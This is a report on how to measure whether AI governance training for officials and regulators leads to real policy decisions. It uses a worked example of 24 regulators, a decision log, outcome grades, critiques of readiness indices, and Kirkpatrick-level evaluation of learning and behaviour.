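# How to Measure Whether AI Governance Training Changes Policy Decisions

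## What AI governance training is and what it is meant to change

AI governance training teaches public officials what artificial intelligence systems do, what harm they can cause, and how laws and supervision can limit that harm. Most participants are civil servants, regulators' staff, legislators or judges. Governments, United Nations agencies, universities and charities organise the training. Development agencies class it as capacity building, which means organised effort to improve what officials and their institutions can do. Capacity building can also include money and equipment, but this report focuses on training, fellowships and advice.

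Sponsors usually pay for AI governance training because they expect a ministry or regulator to act differently afterwards, such as by writing a rule, opening an inspection or refusing a purchase. It is much harder to find out whether the institution did so than whether the course went well.

Capacity building received unusual political attention in 2026. On 6 and 7 July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a yearly meeting that the General Assembly set up by consensus in August 2025. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named capacity at the opening as one of four priorities, along with safety, human rights and transparency. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and the next session will be in New York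 in May 2027. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, while other accounts give more than 4,200.

Governments rank capacity building higher still. In more than 1,500 written submissions collected before the meeting, they were the only group of contributors to put it first, while most of the others put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies. Training may appeal partly because it is easy to agree on. The legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared the delegations' statements in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay appealed to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and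 China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. The three scholars singled out access to AI, together with the capability to govern it, as the theme that could produce actual commitments. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, wanted any such commitments to come with financing and "measurable progress", a phrase that leaves open what would be measured.

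### The main kinds of programme

The massive open online course, or MOOC, has the widest reach because classroom space doesn't limit enrollment. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, offers one for officials. *Learning corner*, the training page of ReSPA, a school of public administration for the Western Balkans, lists six modules for the course, ranging from data governance and human rights to leading digital transformation. Participants watch videos, take quizzes, do exercises with chatbots such as ChatGPT and write a personal action plan.

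Short courses for regulators are for fewer people, who have a defined legal duty. The EU's AI Act created new requirements for the national authorities that supervise AI systems, and many of those authorities had little experience of the work. So from December 2023 to December 2025, UNESCO trained staff of the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure and its counterparts elsewhere in the EU. More than 700 civil servants from over 15 member states attended in person, according to the European Commission's *Supervising Artificial Intelligence by Competent Authorities*. The training used a board game and case studies, including one on an algorithm that determines unemployment benefits.

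Such courses vary in length. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the mobile industry body GSMA held a two-day course in Cairo for policymakers from Egypt, Libya, Sudan, Tanzania and Jordan, iAfrica reported. The ITU Academy, the ITU's training arm, ran a longer one in October 2025 for up to 30 participants, who first had to score 70% on each of two online quizzes. They then spent five days in Geneva, where they drafted a five-year AI governance roadmap for their country or institution. The programme for the last day included a commitment to champion a change in their own organisation.

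A fellowship gives one person months of paid time instead of a week. TechCongress places technologists in the offices of members and committees of the US Congress, where they work on legislation. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) recommends fellowships for policymakers as one way for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania to gain a larger role in AI governance.

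Finally, an organisation can place an adviser inside a ministry. The Tony Blair Institute, a London-based non-profit, has staff working alongside ministers and officials in many countries, and AI is prominent in its advice. Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* reports that participants at a conference on AI in emerging economies wanted a similar but more permanent arrangement, with AI and data professionals working within ministries and local administrations so that expertise develops there.

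The differences between these formats matter for evaluation. An online learner has to introduce an idea to an institution alone. An adviser may draft a rule that the ministry adopts, even though none of its permanent staff have learned anything. Testing the staff would then miss the adviser's effect on policy. The ministry might also be unable to revise the rule after the adviser leaves, which an evaluator would miss by looking only at the rule.

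### Governing AI and using AI

Courses called AI training have two different aims. Some prepare officials to govern AI by writing rules for it, supervising the firms that build or deploy it, and deciding what the state may buy. Others prepare officials to use AI in their own work, for instance to summarise files or answer letters. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), on two cases in the Brazilian government, concerns the second kind, since its full title links a structured training method to gains in productivity. Productivity is a sensible measure for a course on using AI, but it would be a poor one for a course on supervising banks that use AI, because graduates might well work more slowly if they had more to check.

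Many programmes teach officials both to govern AI and to use it. UNDP's *AI for Government* course covers drafting policy and regulation ("As a Regulator"), tools to improve government operations ("As a User"), and partnerships and skills ("As an Enabler"). The ITU Academy says the joint ITU and UNESCO programme strengthens institutions' capacity to "design, adopt, and govern" AI. Combining the two is reasonable, since an inspector who has never seen a chatbot invent a citation may supervise chatbots badly. But it makes the effect on governance harder to measure, because a former participant who reports having "applied the course at work" could mean a new inspection procedure or a faster way of writing minutes.

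The participants at Wilton Park argued that governments should measure outcomes instead of counting pilots launched and officials trained. Most of the outcomes they listed were faster processing, fiscal savings, less fraud and better services. These are results of using AI, and a regulator could achieve all of them without changing any rule for anyone else. Using AI and governing it can overlap, as when a ministry adopts a written policy on which chatbots its staff may use and for what. The policy is about using AI, but it is still an act of governance with a date and a text. A workable test is whether the institution made a decision or its staff only worked differently.

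### From attendance to public effect

An invented example, which later sections also use, illustrates the steps. A training organisation holds a five-day course on auditing AI systems for 48 officials, two from each of 24 regulators. An AI audit here is a structured check of a system's data, testing, records and results against stated requirements. The organisers hope that within 18 months each regulator will add a written AI audit requirement to its supervisory procedures, the internal rules on what inspectors examine in a firm. Although 48 officials attend, the course can lead to at most 24 such decisions, one per regulator.

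AI governance training is meant to benefit the public through a series of steps. Participants attend the course, learn from it and change how they work, which influences an institution's decision, and that decision affects the public. Evaluators call a written account of such steps and their assumptions a theory of change. The widely used Kirkpatrick levels (reaction, learning, behaviour and results) include many of the same steps.

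The first link, from attendance to learning, fails when the content is too elementary or too abstract, or when a regulator sends whoever is available. Test scores can hide this failure, because an official who already audits algorithms can score well on the final test without learning anything from the course.

People often learn from training without changing how they work, as evidence from well before AI governance training shows. *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008), by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, evaluated the training that the Bank financed in all fields, then worth about $720 million a year. Most of that training led individuals to learn something, but only about half of it led to substantial changes in behaviour at work or to greater capacity for development, according to the executive summary as reproduced by The Communication Initiative. The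 evaluators surveyed six countries and did field studies in four more, as Bretton Woods Project's *Training for nothing* (2008) recounts, and they also found that the Bank did not adequately monitor or evaluate the results. Poor outcomes came most often from content that was irrelevant to the institution's needs, or from trainees' lack of incentives or resources to apply what they knew, according to the summary in OverDrive's *Using Training to Build Capacity*. The figure of one half is not a forecast for AI courses, because the subjects and institutions differ, but the reasons for failure apply more easily. An official in the example may come home able to audit a credit-scoring model and find that the regulator has no legal power to obtain the model, or that the manager wants last month's backlog cleared first.

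Even when training changes how people work, it may not change policy decisions. Two inspectors can start asking firms for audit reports on their own initiative, but they usually cannot amend the procedures. An amendment requires the agreement of a head of department, a legal opinion, and perhaps a board vote and a public consultation. Any of the people involved can object, and none of them attended the course. If the two inspectors change jobs, the practice may stop, which is one reason to prefer a written requirement to an informal practice.

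A decision can also have no practical effect, for example if inspectors skip the new requirement or firms hire auditors who find nothing. When a decision does have an effect, the public benefit may be loans that a faulty system would otherwise have wrongly refused, which are hard to count and may come years later. An evaluation of a course will therefore usually focus on the decision and treat public effect as a longer-term matter. However, a documented decision shows only that the institution acted, not whether anyone is better off.

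Losses compound along the chain. If each of the four links after attendance holds in four cases out of five, which would be a good performance, the share of cases that reach the public is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If each link holds half the time, the share falls to about 6%. Real links are less independent than this, since a regulator that is keen on audits will probably send better-prepared people and also adopt the rule more readily. But the register would show the same 48 names even if every later link had failed, so attendance gives only an upper limit on what a course can have done.

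### Outputs, outcomes and causes

An output is what a programme delivers, such as courses held, people enrolled and certificates issued. A policy outcome is a dated, documented decision by an institution, such as a rule, a budget line, a procedure, an appointment or an enforcement action. The two are easy to confuse when a course produces documents that look like policy. A five-year roadmap that participants draft in a classroom in Geneva is an output, however good it is, and becomes a policy outcome only when a ministry adopts it. A participant's promise to push for a change is also an output.

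Suppose nine of the 24 regulators in the example adopt a written audit requirement within 18 months. To know what the course achieved, the organisers also need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. If six of the nine would have adopted the requirement anyway, the course made a difference in three. This is plausible, because a regulator that releases two officials for a week to study AI audits may well have audits on its agenda already, and may also be under pressure from a new law. Evaluators can't observe the counterfactual directly, so they have to estimate it, for instance from similar regulators that sent no one.

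Whether the course made a difference depends on the deadline chosen. A regulator might adopt the requirement in month 12 with the course and in month 30 without it. The course has then made a difference at 18 months but not at 36, when the requirement would be in place either way. In that case, the course brought the decision forward by a year and a half, which may matter a good deal if firms are deploying faulty systems in the meantime.

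A course can also be one cause of a decision without being the only cause. Suppose a regulator adopts the requirement after a scandal over an automated lending system. Its director wanted to respond, a new law gave it the power to demand audits, and one of its two trained officials had a workable draft ready. Without the draft, the director might have settled for a press statement, and without the scandal, the draft might have gone unused. In that case both made a difference, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the decision the course caused. An organiser who announces that the course "led to" the new rule suggests that the course was enough by itself, which is almost never true of a decision by a public body. Evidence can support or refute the more modest claim that, without the course, the rule would have come later, been weaker, or not been adopted at all. That claim fails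 if, for example, the regulator's legal department had already written an equivalent draft before the course began.

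## Choosing the decision to measure before the course begins

If organisers choose the decision before the course begins, they can check whether it was already under way. In the week before the course, one phone call is enough to find out whether a regulator's lawyers already have a draft. Two years later, some of the people involved will have moved on, and the rest may remember having supported the idea all along. Public institutions also make many decisions, so across 24 regulators and 18 months, somebody will almost certainly do something about AI. Organisers who only start looking afterwards will find it and credit the course.

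The organisers have to choose a decision that an institution may or may not take. A goal such as "better AI governance" is unsuitable because no document could show that it had not been met.

### From a general aim to a named decision

The first step is to find out what the institution lacks. UNDP's *Parliamentary Assembly of Bosnia and Herzegovina lays the foundation* (2026) describes such an assessment, which used surveys, interviews and workshops and followed a framework from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of parliaments. Assembly staff were already using AI tools, but without common standards or an institutional policy. That finding points to a possible decision, which is to adopt a written policy on AI use. UNDP also trained more than 40 members of the secretariat for two days and helped the Assembly choose its priorities. Other organisers have begun to combine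 assessment with training. ReSPA's *From readiness to action* (2026) describes a training in Zagreb in March 2026, held by ReSPA, the Croatian school of public administration and UNESCO, that included a pilot assessment.

Governments can also do much of the diagnosis themselves. The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit helps them map existing policies and find gaps. The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* reports that Southeast Asian officials at workshops in Bangkok also wanted help deciding what order to take actions in.

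Organisers should distinguish a lack of knowledge from a lack of legal power, money or interest, since a course can supply only knowledge. In the 24-regulator example, they would ask each regulator, before accepting any names, whether it is legally allowed to demand a firm's test records, whether its procedures mention AI, whether anyone has begun a draft, and who would have to sign. A regulator without the power to obtain records can't usefully require an audit. Within 18 months, it may only be able to ask its ministry for that power.

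The organisers next write a theory of change specific to these regulators. In it, two officials learn to judge an audit report. Within three months they draft a new procedure, the head of supervision accepts it, the legal department finds no obstacle, the board votes for it, and inspectors apply it. Each step depends on an assumption about a particular person, and writing the steps down often shows that the most important person hasn't been invited. Here that person is the head of supervision, whom the organisers could still invite for the last day. The same steps will later help test whether the course was a cause of the decision.

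The decision should be narrow enough that two strangers with the same files would agree on whether it happened. "The regulator strengthens its oversight of AI in lending" is too vague. "The board amends the inspection manual so that inspectors must ask every lender that uses AI to score applicants for an audit report" is specific enough, and it names the body that can make the decision.

The deadline depends on the institution's calendar. In January 2026, the Council of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina (2026) adopted a programme of all its planned activities for the year, based on proposals from the country's institutions. An official who came home from a course in June with a proposal for ministers might have to wait for the next programme. A sensible plan sets one main date, such as month 18, and a second at month 36, because the course may only have brought forward a decision the institution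 would have made anyway.

Then the organisers record the baseline, which is where the decision stands on the day before the course, including any steps already under way. Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, has no dedicated AI law, according to the law firm guide *AI laws and regulation in Bosnia and Herzegovina* by CMS. But on 12 June 2025 its ministers approved the basis for joining the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights and authorised a signature, as FENA's *BiH to join Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported. The country signed on 9 December, according to the Council of Europe. If Bosnia ratified the treaty in 2027, anyone who had trained Bosnian officials in 2026 could be tempted to claim the credit. A baseline would show that the process had started a year before the course.

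### The decision log

A decision log lists the decisions the programme might affect and what happened to each. The extract below covers five of the 24 regulators. The organisers fill in the first three columns before the course and the last two at month 18.

| Regulator | Decision and who can take it | Position at month 0 | Position at month 18 | Document on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Board adds an AI audit requirement to the inspection manual | Nothing written or planned | Adopted in month 13 | Board minutes, new manual |
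| B | Same, by the board | Legal department wrote a draft four months earlier | Adopted in month 5 | Earlier draft, board minutes |
| C | Same, by order of the director | In the annual work plan because of a new law | Drafted, awaiting a legal opinion | Draft, request for the opinion |
| D | Same, by the board | Nothing written or planned | Board decided against it and will review in two years | Published board paper |
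| E | Same, but the ministry must first grant access to firms' records | No legal power | No change | Letter from the regulator |

Regulator B acted fastest, so the organisers will want to include it in their annual report, but the course probably influenced its decision least. Suppose four of the nine regulators that adopted the requirement already had a draft at month 0. The course can't have prompted those drafts, though it may have improved or hastened them. It might have prompted the other five adoptions, but some of those regulators would have acted anyway.

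Regulator E stays in the total even though its case was hopeless from the start, because dropping it would raise the success rate from 9 in 24 to 9 in 23, and dropping a few more such cases would raise it much further. If a regulator does something valuable that nobody foresaw, the organisers add it to the log with the date they added it and count it separately. They should also send a copy of the log's first three columns to somebody outside the programme before the course begins, so that nobody can later revise the baseline unnoticed.

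Each entry needs a supporting document, since participants' recollections are likely to favour the course. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries by a China-based international organisation, sets a useful minimum. For every finding, it records the source's publishing body, title, date and web address, along with the evidence for the judgment. It relies on public material, so "No" in its data means only that the researchers found nothing. An evaluator studying 24 regulators can do better by asking each one for its documents, particularly as inspection manuals are often confidential.

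### Grades of policy outcome

Between "nothing happened" and "the rule is in force" there are several stages at which a decision can stop. It helps to grade them.

| Grade | What has happened | Documents that prove it | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the agenda | The body with the power to decide has agreed to consider the matter | Work programme, meeting agenda, written instruction to staff | Annual planning |
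| Drafted | The institution has a text that it treats as its own | Dated draft on the official file, consultation notice | Legal review and consultation |
| Adopted | The body has approved the text | Signed order, minutes of the vote, official gazette | Meeting dates, objections |
| Funded | Somebody has money or staff to carry it out | Budget line, appointment, contract | The next budget |
| Enforced | Officials have applied it to a real case | Inspection report, order to correct a fault, penalty | Start date of the rule, inspection cycle |

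General figures for how long each grade takes are hard to find, and an average across inspection manuals and acts of parliament would be of little use to an evaluator. In the Bosnian treaty case, the signature came 180 days after ministers authorised it, although the text was already final, and ratification comes after signature. An evaluator can get a better estimate from the institution's own record by dating each stage of its last three or four comparable amendments. Until they have those dates, the organisers in the example might assume three months for a place on the agenda, six for a draft, 12 to 18 for adoption, the next annual budget for funding and up to a year after adoption for the first enforcement. On those assumptions, an evaluation at month 18 would record most of the adoptions but very little enforcement.

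Any report should record adoption and enforcement separately. The World Internet Conference's researchers state that "adoption of a rule is not equivalent to implementation", and they accept only records of action, such as enforcement or an emergency exercise, as indicators of implementation. In their assessment of national law and policy, a country with an AI strategy and ethical principles but no binding rules reaches the second-lowest of five tiers. A country with a dedicated rule reaches the middle tier, and it needs an investigation, penalty or similar action on a specific product to go higher.

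Regulators don't always reach the grades in this order. A regulator can fine a firm for a faulty AI system under an old consumer law, without adopting anything new, and an amended manual may need no extra money. Adding the grades up as points would be a mistake, both because the order varies and because nobody knows how many agenda items are worth one enforcement action. Reporting how many regulators reached each grade is clearer.

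### What became of the roadmap?

From 15 to 19 June 2026, the ITU and ReSPA held a course in Sarajevo on AI governance in practice, with EU support. Officials, regulators, professionals and members of civil society from the Western Balkans, Ukraine, Moldova and Armenia took part in simulations and role play, and they "co-developed and presented" five-year AI governance roadmaps for their institutions or countries, according to ReSPA (2026). The roadmaps covered priority risks, policy milestones, oversight and the involvement of interested groups.

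That exercise is demanding, and a participant who can do it has probably learned something. But like the Geneva roadmaps, these are outputs, and they don't even count as drafted under the grades above, because a text becomes an institution's draft only when the institution files it as its own. ReSPA's announcement is dated the first day, so it could hardly have reported an adoption. A classroom roadmap may also be far from a government's, as the Geneva course shows. *Capacity Development for Digital Transformation*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), records that the course brought together 33 people from 31 countries. Nearly every participant was therefore the only one from their country, and no single official can commit a government to five years of policy.

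By contrast, the roadmap that UNDP helped to produce is a policy outcome, because the Parliamentary Assembly of Bosnia and Herzegovina had adopted it by early August 2026. It mostly concerns parliament's own use of AI, and the first pilots are for tasks such as transcribing sessions. The roadmap has reached the grade "adopted", but the internal policies for responsible use that it promises as one of its three priorities are only on the agenda. It is unclear how much the training contributed, because it came as a package with the assessment and the choice of priorities, and the account is from the organisation that provided all three.

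The organisers of the Sarajevo course could still make the roadmaps measurable. They would choose one milestone from each roadmap that is due within the first year, ask the participant which body can approve it, and log the milestone. After six months they would check whether that body had put the milestone in its work programme. If most of the milestones had not been included, the exercise may still be good teaching, but the organisers could no longer present the roadmaps as evidence of policy change.

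### National indices and policy databases

A national index provides a single number from data someone else has collected, so using one can seem to avoid all this work. The Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, covers 195 countries. In the 2025 edition, the Philippines rose seven places to 49th, with 57.76 points out of 100 (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*). Anyone who had trained officials in Manila that year might see the rise as a good sign.

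Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compiled the index from 69 indicators, including measures of computing infrastructure, online public services, the local AI industry and national security. If all 69 counted equally, a country that went from zero to full marks on one of them would gain about 1.4 points. An audit requirement in one regulator's manual would probably not change any of the indicators.

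Changes in method can also move a country much further in the rankings than a course could. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, whereas the 2025 edition measures how far it can use AI to benefit the public. China rose from 23rd to 8th in the 2025 edition, and some of that rise may be due to this change. Oxford Insights had ranked China 6th in the version it published in December 2025, but replaced that version in January, which moved China down two places without any new policy.

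The OECD's own index has other limits. The OECD (2026) combines 28 indicators of how far its member countries have implemented its recommendation on AI, and estimates missing values. The index covers only members, so it leaves out the countries that sent people to Sarajevo. NRAT (2026), Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, notes that the results published in 2026 are for 2023 and 2024. A course in 2025 could not have affected them. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points to the OECD's caveat that comparable data are scarce, and warns against mistaking indicators for a complete picture of how well a country governs AI.

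Some scores depend on what governments report about themselves. The OECD scores governments' answers to a survey for the AI part of its Digital Government Index, and it has no 2025 data for Germany or the United States, according to its *Adopting and governing AI in government*. Training could distort such a score directly, because an official who fills in the survey after taking a course may recognise more of her government's existing practices as AI governance, or judge them more harshly.

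UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology is more a diagnosis than a ranking. It examines a country's laws, institutions and skills against UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and leads to a country report with advice, which makes it a sensible source for a baseline. But a country that has completed it only once has no later assessment to compare with that baseline, and a second assessment would still cover the whole country rather than the specific decision a course is meant to change.

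Policy databases are closer to what an evaluator needs because they list individual initiatives. The OECD's has entries from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, many of them supplied by national contact points. The number of entries is still a poor measure. OECD (2025) shows that the database lists the OECD's own index as an initiative, and the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* says an update to the database brought "dramatically increasing coverage". A country's count can therefore rise because a contact point has been diligent. The dates are also unreliable. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* found that the earliest start date was 1969, for an Italian supercomputing centre. That is when the research consortium behind the centre began, probably well before the centre itself. An evaluator can use the database to find a document, but should take the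 date from the document.

### Indices that reward training

A further problem is that some indices give credit for the training itself. The World Internet Conference's assessment of readiness to govern frontier AI (the most capable models and systems built on them) is a useful example because its researchers published their rules in full. They checked 130 yes-or-no facts for each country, grouped them under 22 indicators, and gave each indicator a tier from S, the highest, through A, B and C to D. They did not calculate overall scores, and they rejected any use of the results as a ranking.

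One of the 22 indicators concerns the resources that a government devotes to AI governance. It covers seven facts, including whether an AI training programme for civil servants exists. A country with a permanent AI governance body and nothing else on the list is in Tier C, and starting a training programme moves it to Tier B. A country with both the permanent body and mandatory rules for the government's own use of AI is already in Tier B, and a training programme moves it to Tier A, which the researchers describe as "relatively stable arrangements". A country also gets credit for domestic governance training under a separate indicator on capacity building.

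Counting training is reasonable in an assessment of readiness, since training is arguably part of being ready, but it makes the score circular as evidence that training works. The country would move up on the first day of the course, even if participants learned nothing. The same problem affects an index of AI use in the public sector by the research firm Public First, which includes access to AI training in its composite score. The data come from a survey of 3,335 public sector workers in ten countries, according to Public First's *Methodology*, so a programme large enough to show up in the survey would raise the score regardless of its effect.

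An evaluator could avoid the circularity by removing the training items from an index, but the remaining items would still be too coarse. For instance, the World Internet Conference's researchers record whether any sectoral authority in a country has issued binding AI rules. Once one authority has done so, the answer is yes, and it stays the same if a second regulator adopts an audit requirement. Indices are still useful for deciding which countries to invite and for describing the conditions in which a regulator works.

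### The objection that this measures lobbying

Even if the organisers do everything properly and nine regulators adopt the audit requirement, a critic could object that they have measured lobbying, because they decided in advance that audits were desirable, taught officials to want them, and counted how many regulators adopted them. A trade association could use the same log to count new exemptions for its members after inviting 48 officials to a seminar.

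The objection is strong because courses can push officials either way, as in a Pakistani trial where budgets moved in opposite directions depending on what the course taught. It is strongest where one organisation teaches, recommends and scores policy. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) runs clinics on AI policy and also ranks the AI policies and practices of 80 countries. More than 1,000 clinic participants contributed to the 2025 edition of the ranking, according to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). This is not improper, but if a country rose in the ranking after its officials attended a clinic, the rise would show that the country had moved towards CAIDP's view of good policy. It would not show that people there were better protected.

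A new rule is not always the right answer, either. The OECD reports that Singapore relies on existing legislation, voluntary guidance and testing tools, and updates its approach as evidence comes in. A course that helped Singaporean officials do this well would have failed if it were measured by the number of new AI rules. Iida and colleagues face the same difficulty in their index. They call their framework normative, meaning it contains a view of what governments ought to consider, but they credit voluntary programmes as well as laws.

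One reply is to measure how the institution decided instead of what it decided. The evaluator would check whether the regulator set out the problem with evidence, compared an audit requirement with at least one alternative and with taking no action, consulted the firms and the people affected, published its reasons, and set a review date. Raters who don't know which regulators sent anyone to the course could score the files. The evaluator could also count a reasoned refusal as a success. Regulator D in the log decided against the requirement, published a paper explaining why, and will review the decision in two years. If the course taught its officials to ask better questions, the refusal may be as good a result as Regulator A's adoption of the requirement.

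These replies make the measure fairer, but also easier to satisfy. If both yes and no count as success, a regulator has to do very little to succeed, so the measure must exclude silence, postponement and reasons written after the vote. Even then, an institution can follow the procedure without letting it affect the decision. The World Internet Conference gives credit to governments that consult the public and publish a summary of the comments, and a government can do both without changing its policy. Boards also sometimes produce bad rules through careful procedures and occasionally make good decisions in a hurry, so the assumption that a better process leads to better results for the public needs its own evidence.

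The preference for consultation and published reasons is also a view about how to govern, though far more people agree on it than on AI audits. Somebody also has to judge whether Regulator D's reasons were good, and a trainer who believes in audits is the wrong person to do it. If a sponsor's real aim is to get audit requirements adopted, the honest course is to say so and to report that "nine regulators adopted the rule we recommend", which anyone can check against the log. Claiming that "nine regulators now govern AI better" would need evidence about how the rule affects firms and their customers.

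## Measuring learning and changed work with the Kirkpatrick levels

Evaluators can see from a decision log that nine of the 24 regulators in the example adopted an audit requirement, but not why the other 15 didn't. Their officials may have learned nothing in the five days, or they may have learned a lot but returned to a head of supervision with other priorities, in which case rewriting the course would waste money. To find out, evaluators measure the steps between the classroom and the decision, and most use four levels that the American management professor Donald Kirkpatrick set out in the 1950s.

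Kirkpatrick published four short articles in 1959 and 1960, one for each level. Reaction is what participants thought of the course, learning is what they know or can do afterwards, behaviour is what they do differently at work, and results are what changes for the organisation. Kirkpatrick's son James and daughter-in-law Wendy later revised the scheme. They tell planners to start from the desired results and work backwards, and they count confidence and commitment as part of learning, alongside knowledge and skill. They also added "required drivers" to the behaviour level, which are whatever keeps people using a new skill, such as a manager's checks or a reward. Other writers have added a fifth level for financial return.

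### The four levels in the AI audit course

| Level | Instrument | Timing | Sample item | False conclusion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Short questionnaire | Last day | "Which session will you use first, and in which inspection?" | People who liked the course learned from it |
| Learning | Test on a realistic case | Before the course, last day, month 3 | "List what is missing from this lender's audit report and write the letter you would send." | People who can do this in class will do it at work |
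| Behaviour | Samples of real work | Files from before the course and from months 3 to 6 | "Send your two latest inspection files on lenders that use AI." | The regulator has changed because two inspectors have |
| Results | Decision log and official documents | Months 18 and 36 | "Does the inspection manual in force require an audit report?" | The course caused the decision |

A reaction questionnaire takes five minutes and is useful. Schuster and Steenmans explain in *Evaluating Management and Leadership Training in the Civil Service* that the Kirkpatricks regard it as an early warning, because people who found a course irrelevant or badly organised are unlikely to apply it. But the questions have to be specific. The World Bank Institute, formerly the Bank's training arm, asked participants six general questions, including one on "overall usefulness". None of the course managers interviewed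 by the World Bank's evaluators had found the answers useful for designing the next course. High ratings are also no evidence of learning. The evaluators cite a 1972 study that found a negative correlation between ratings and learning, and two from the 1990s that found no correlation.

To measure learning, the organisers could give each official an audit report on an invented credit-scoring model, with ten faults deliberately placed in the report. For example, the auditors might have tested the model only on applicants the lender had already approved, or given a single error rate for everybody, which can hide a much higher rate among older applicants. Officials get an hour to list the faults and draft a letter to the lender. The organisers need two such reports of similar difficulty. Half the officials take the first report before the course and the second after it, and the other half take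 them in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for learning. The markers shouldn't know which answers came from before the course. Repeating the test at month 3 with a new case shows how much the officials have retained.

Asking officials to find faults in an audit report takes more work than asking whether they feel able to review one. But the task is close to what inspectors do, and officials can't score well just by feeling confident. A multiple-choice quiz on the definition of an audit would be easier to mark, but it would mostly measure vocabulary.

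To measure behaviour, the evaluator needs to see work that officials did for their own regulator, such as letters asking firms for test results. Where files are confidential, a colleague at the regulator can score them against a sheet that the evaluator supplies and send back only the scores. If a questionnaire is the only option, it should ask how often officials did something in a fixed period. "In the past three months, from how many firms did you request test results for an AI system?" is better than "Do you apply what you learned?", to which nearly everyone will say yes. The evaluator should separately count officials who had no lender with an AI system to inspect, since they haven't had a chance to do anything differently.

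At the results level, evaluators use the decision log, and the usual mistake is to credit the course with everything in it. The World Bank Institute's partnership with the central bank of Bangladesh led to a policy analysis unit that produced high-quality work. But the unit also had the governor's strong support, long-term technical advice, and outside money for equipment and salaries. An evaluator who looked only at the course and the unit would have missed most of what made the unit possible.

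A course for 48 people is also a small sample. Schuster and Steenmans advise having nearly 400 people answer surveys both before and after a course to detect a small effect, which they put at 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). The number required falls with the square of the effect, so with 48 officials the evaluator could reliably detect only effects nearly three times as large. Missing answers shrink the sample further. If half the participants answer the first survey and an unrelated half answer the second, only a quarter have answered both. Schuster and Steenmans raised response rates on British courses by emailing the access code for the online materials only to people who had completed the first survey, and by sending those who completed the last one a personal comparison with their peers.

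### Confidence without knowledge

A trial of a British government course suggests that people can't be relied on to judge their own learning. If they could, most of this effort would be unnecessary. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) reports on a five-day course, spread over two weeks in July 2025, that prepares civil servants to teach their colleagues how to evaluate policies. The task force, a joint unit of the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, runs the course and also evaluated it.

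Departments nominated 118 eligible people for 63 places. The task force drew lots within each department, and the 55 people who missed out became the control group, with a place on the November course. Because the July places were drawn by lot, the two groups should have differed only by chance before the course. Nearly everyone answered both a survey about six weeks before the course and another one after it. The task force counted people who won a place but didn't attend as part of the trained group, so that dropping out couldn't distort the comparison.

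| Outcome | Difference between the groups after the course | 95% confidence interval | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in teaching evaluation, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.84 points higher | 0.60 to 1.08 | 0.92 |
| People across government they would feel comfortable asking for advice | 8 more | 2.2 to 14.0 | 1.25 |
| Score on a knowledge test | 3 percentage points higher | 1 lower to 7 higher | 0.22 |

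The increases in confidence and contacts are large. The task force's summary rounds the gain in confidence up to about one point in five, and the average number of contacts roughly doubled from about seven. The difference in knowledge is not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Participants may still have learned something, because the interval allows for a gain of up to seven points.

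If the task force had measured only confidence, it would have reported a great success, and most readers would have assumed, with almost no evidence, that participants now knew much more about evaluation. An ordinary survey on the last day would also have had no control group, so it couldn't have shown how much of the confidence was due to the course.

The task force had named confidence and contacts as the course's main outcomes in advance and expected only a small gain in knowledge. Participants needed about two years' experience of evaluation to get in, and they answered about two thirds of the test questions correctly before they started. The task force also dropped ten questions that nearly everybody could answer or that didn't distinguish well between people who knew more and people who knew less.

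However, the two groups took the final survey under different conditions. The trained group answered in silence with an invigilator in the room, while the control group answered online, unsupervised, over the following 28 days. Some of the control group may have looked up answers, which would make the gain in knowledge from training look smaller than it was. The trained group rated their own confidence just after spending five days on the course, and may have overrated it.

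It is also unknown whether the more confident people teach better, and better teaching is the point of the course. Participants taught each other two-hour sessions in the second week, so the task force could have gathered some evidence by having independent observers score those sessions and compare them with the same sessions taught by a few people from the control group. Likewise, "people I would feel comfortable asking" is a weaker measure than people someone has asked. Six months after the AI audit course, the organisers could ask each official which other regulators she had consulted, and about which case.

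Courses for British line managers produced similar results. Schuster, Steenmans and Woodhouse (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Foundation, Practitioner and Senior Practitioner Management Training*, surveyed participants before and after three courses of four to five months each. About nine in ten agreed that their course had met its learning outcomes. Scores on a knowledge quiz rose much less than those answers suggest, from 22 to 24 points out of 55 on the Foundation course, from 21 to 24 out of 45 on Practitioner, and from 14 to 17 out of 25 on Senior Practitioner.

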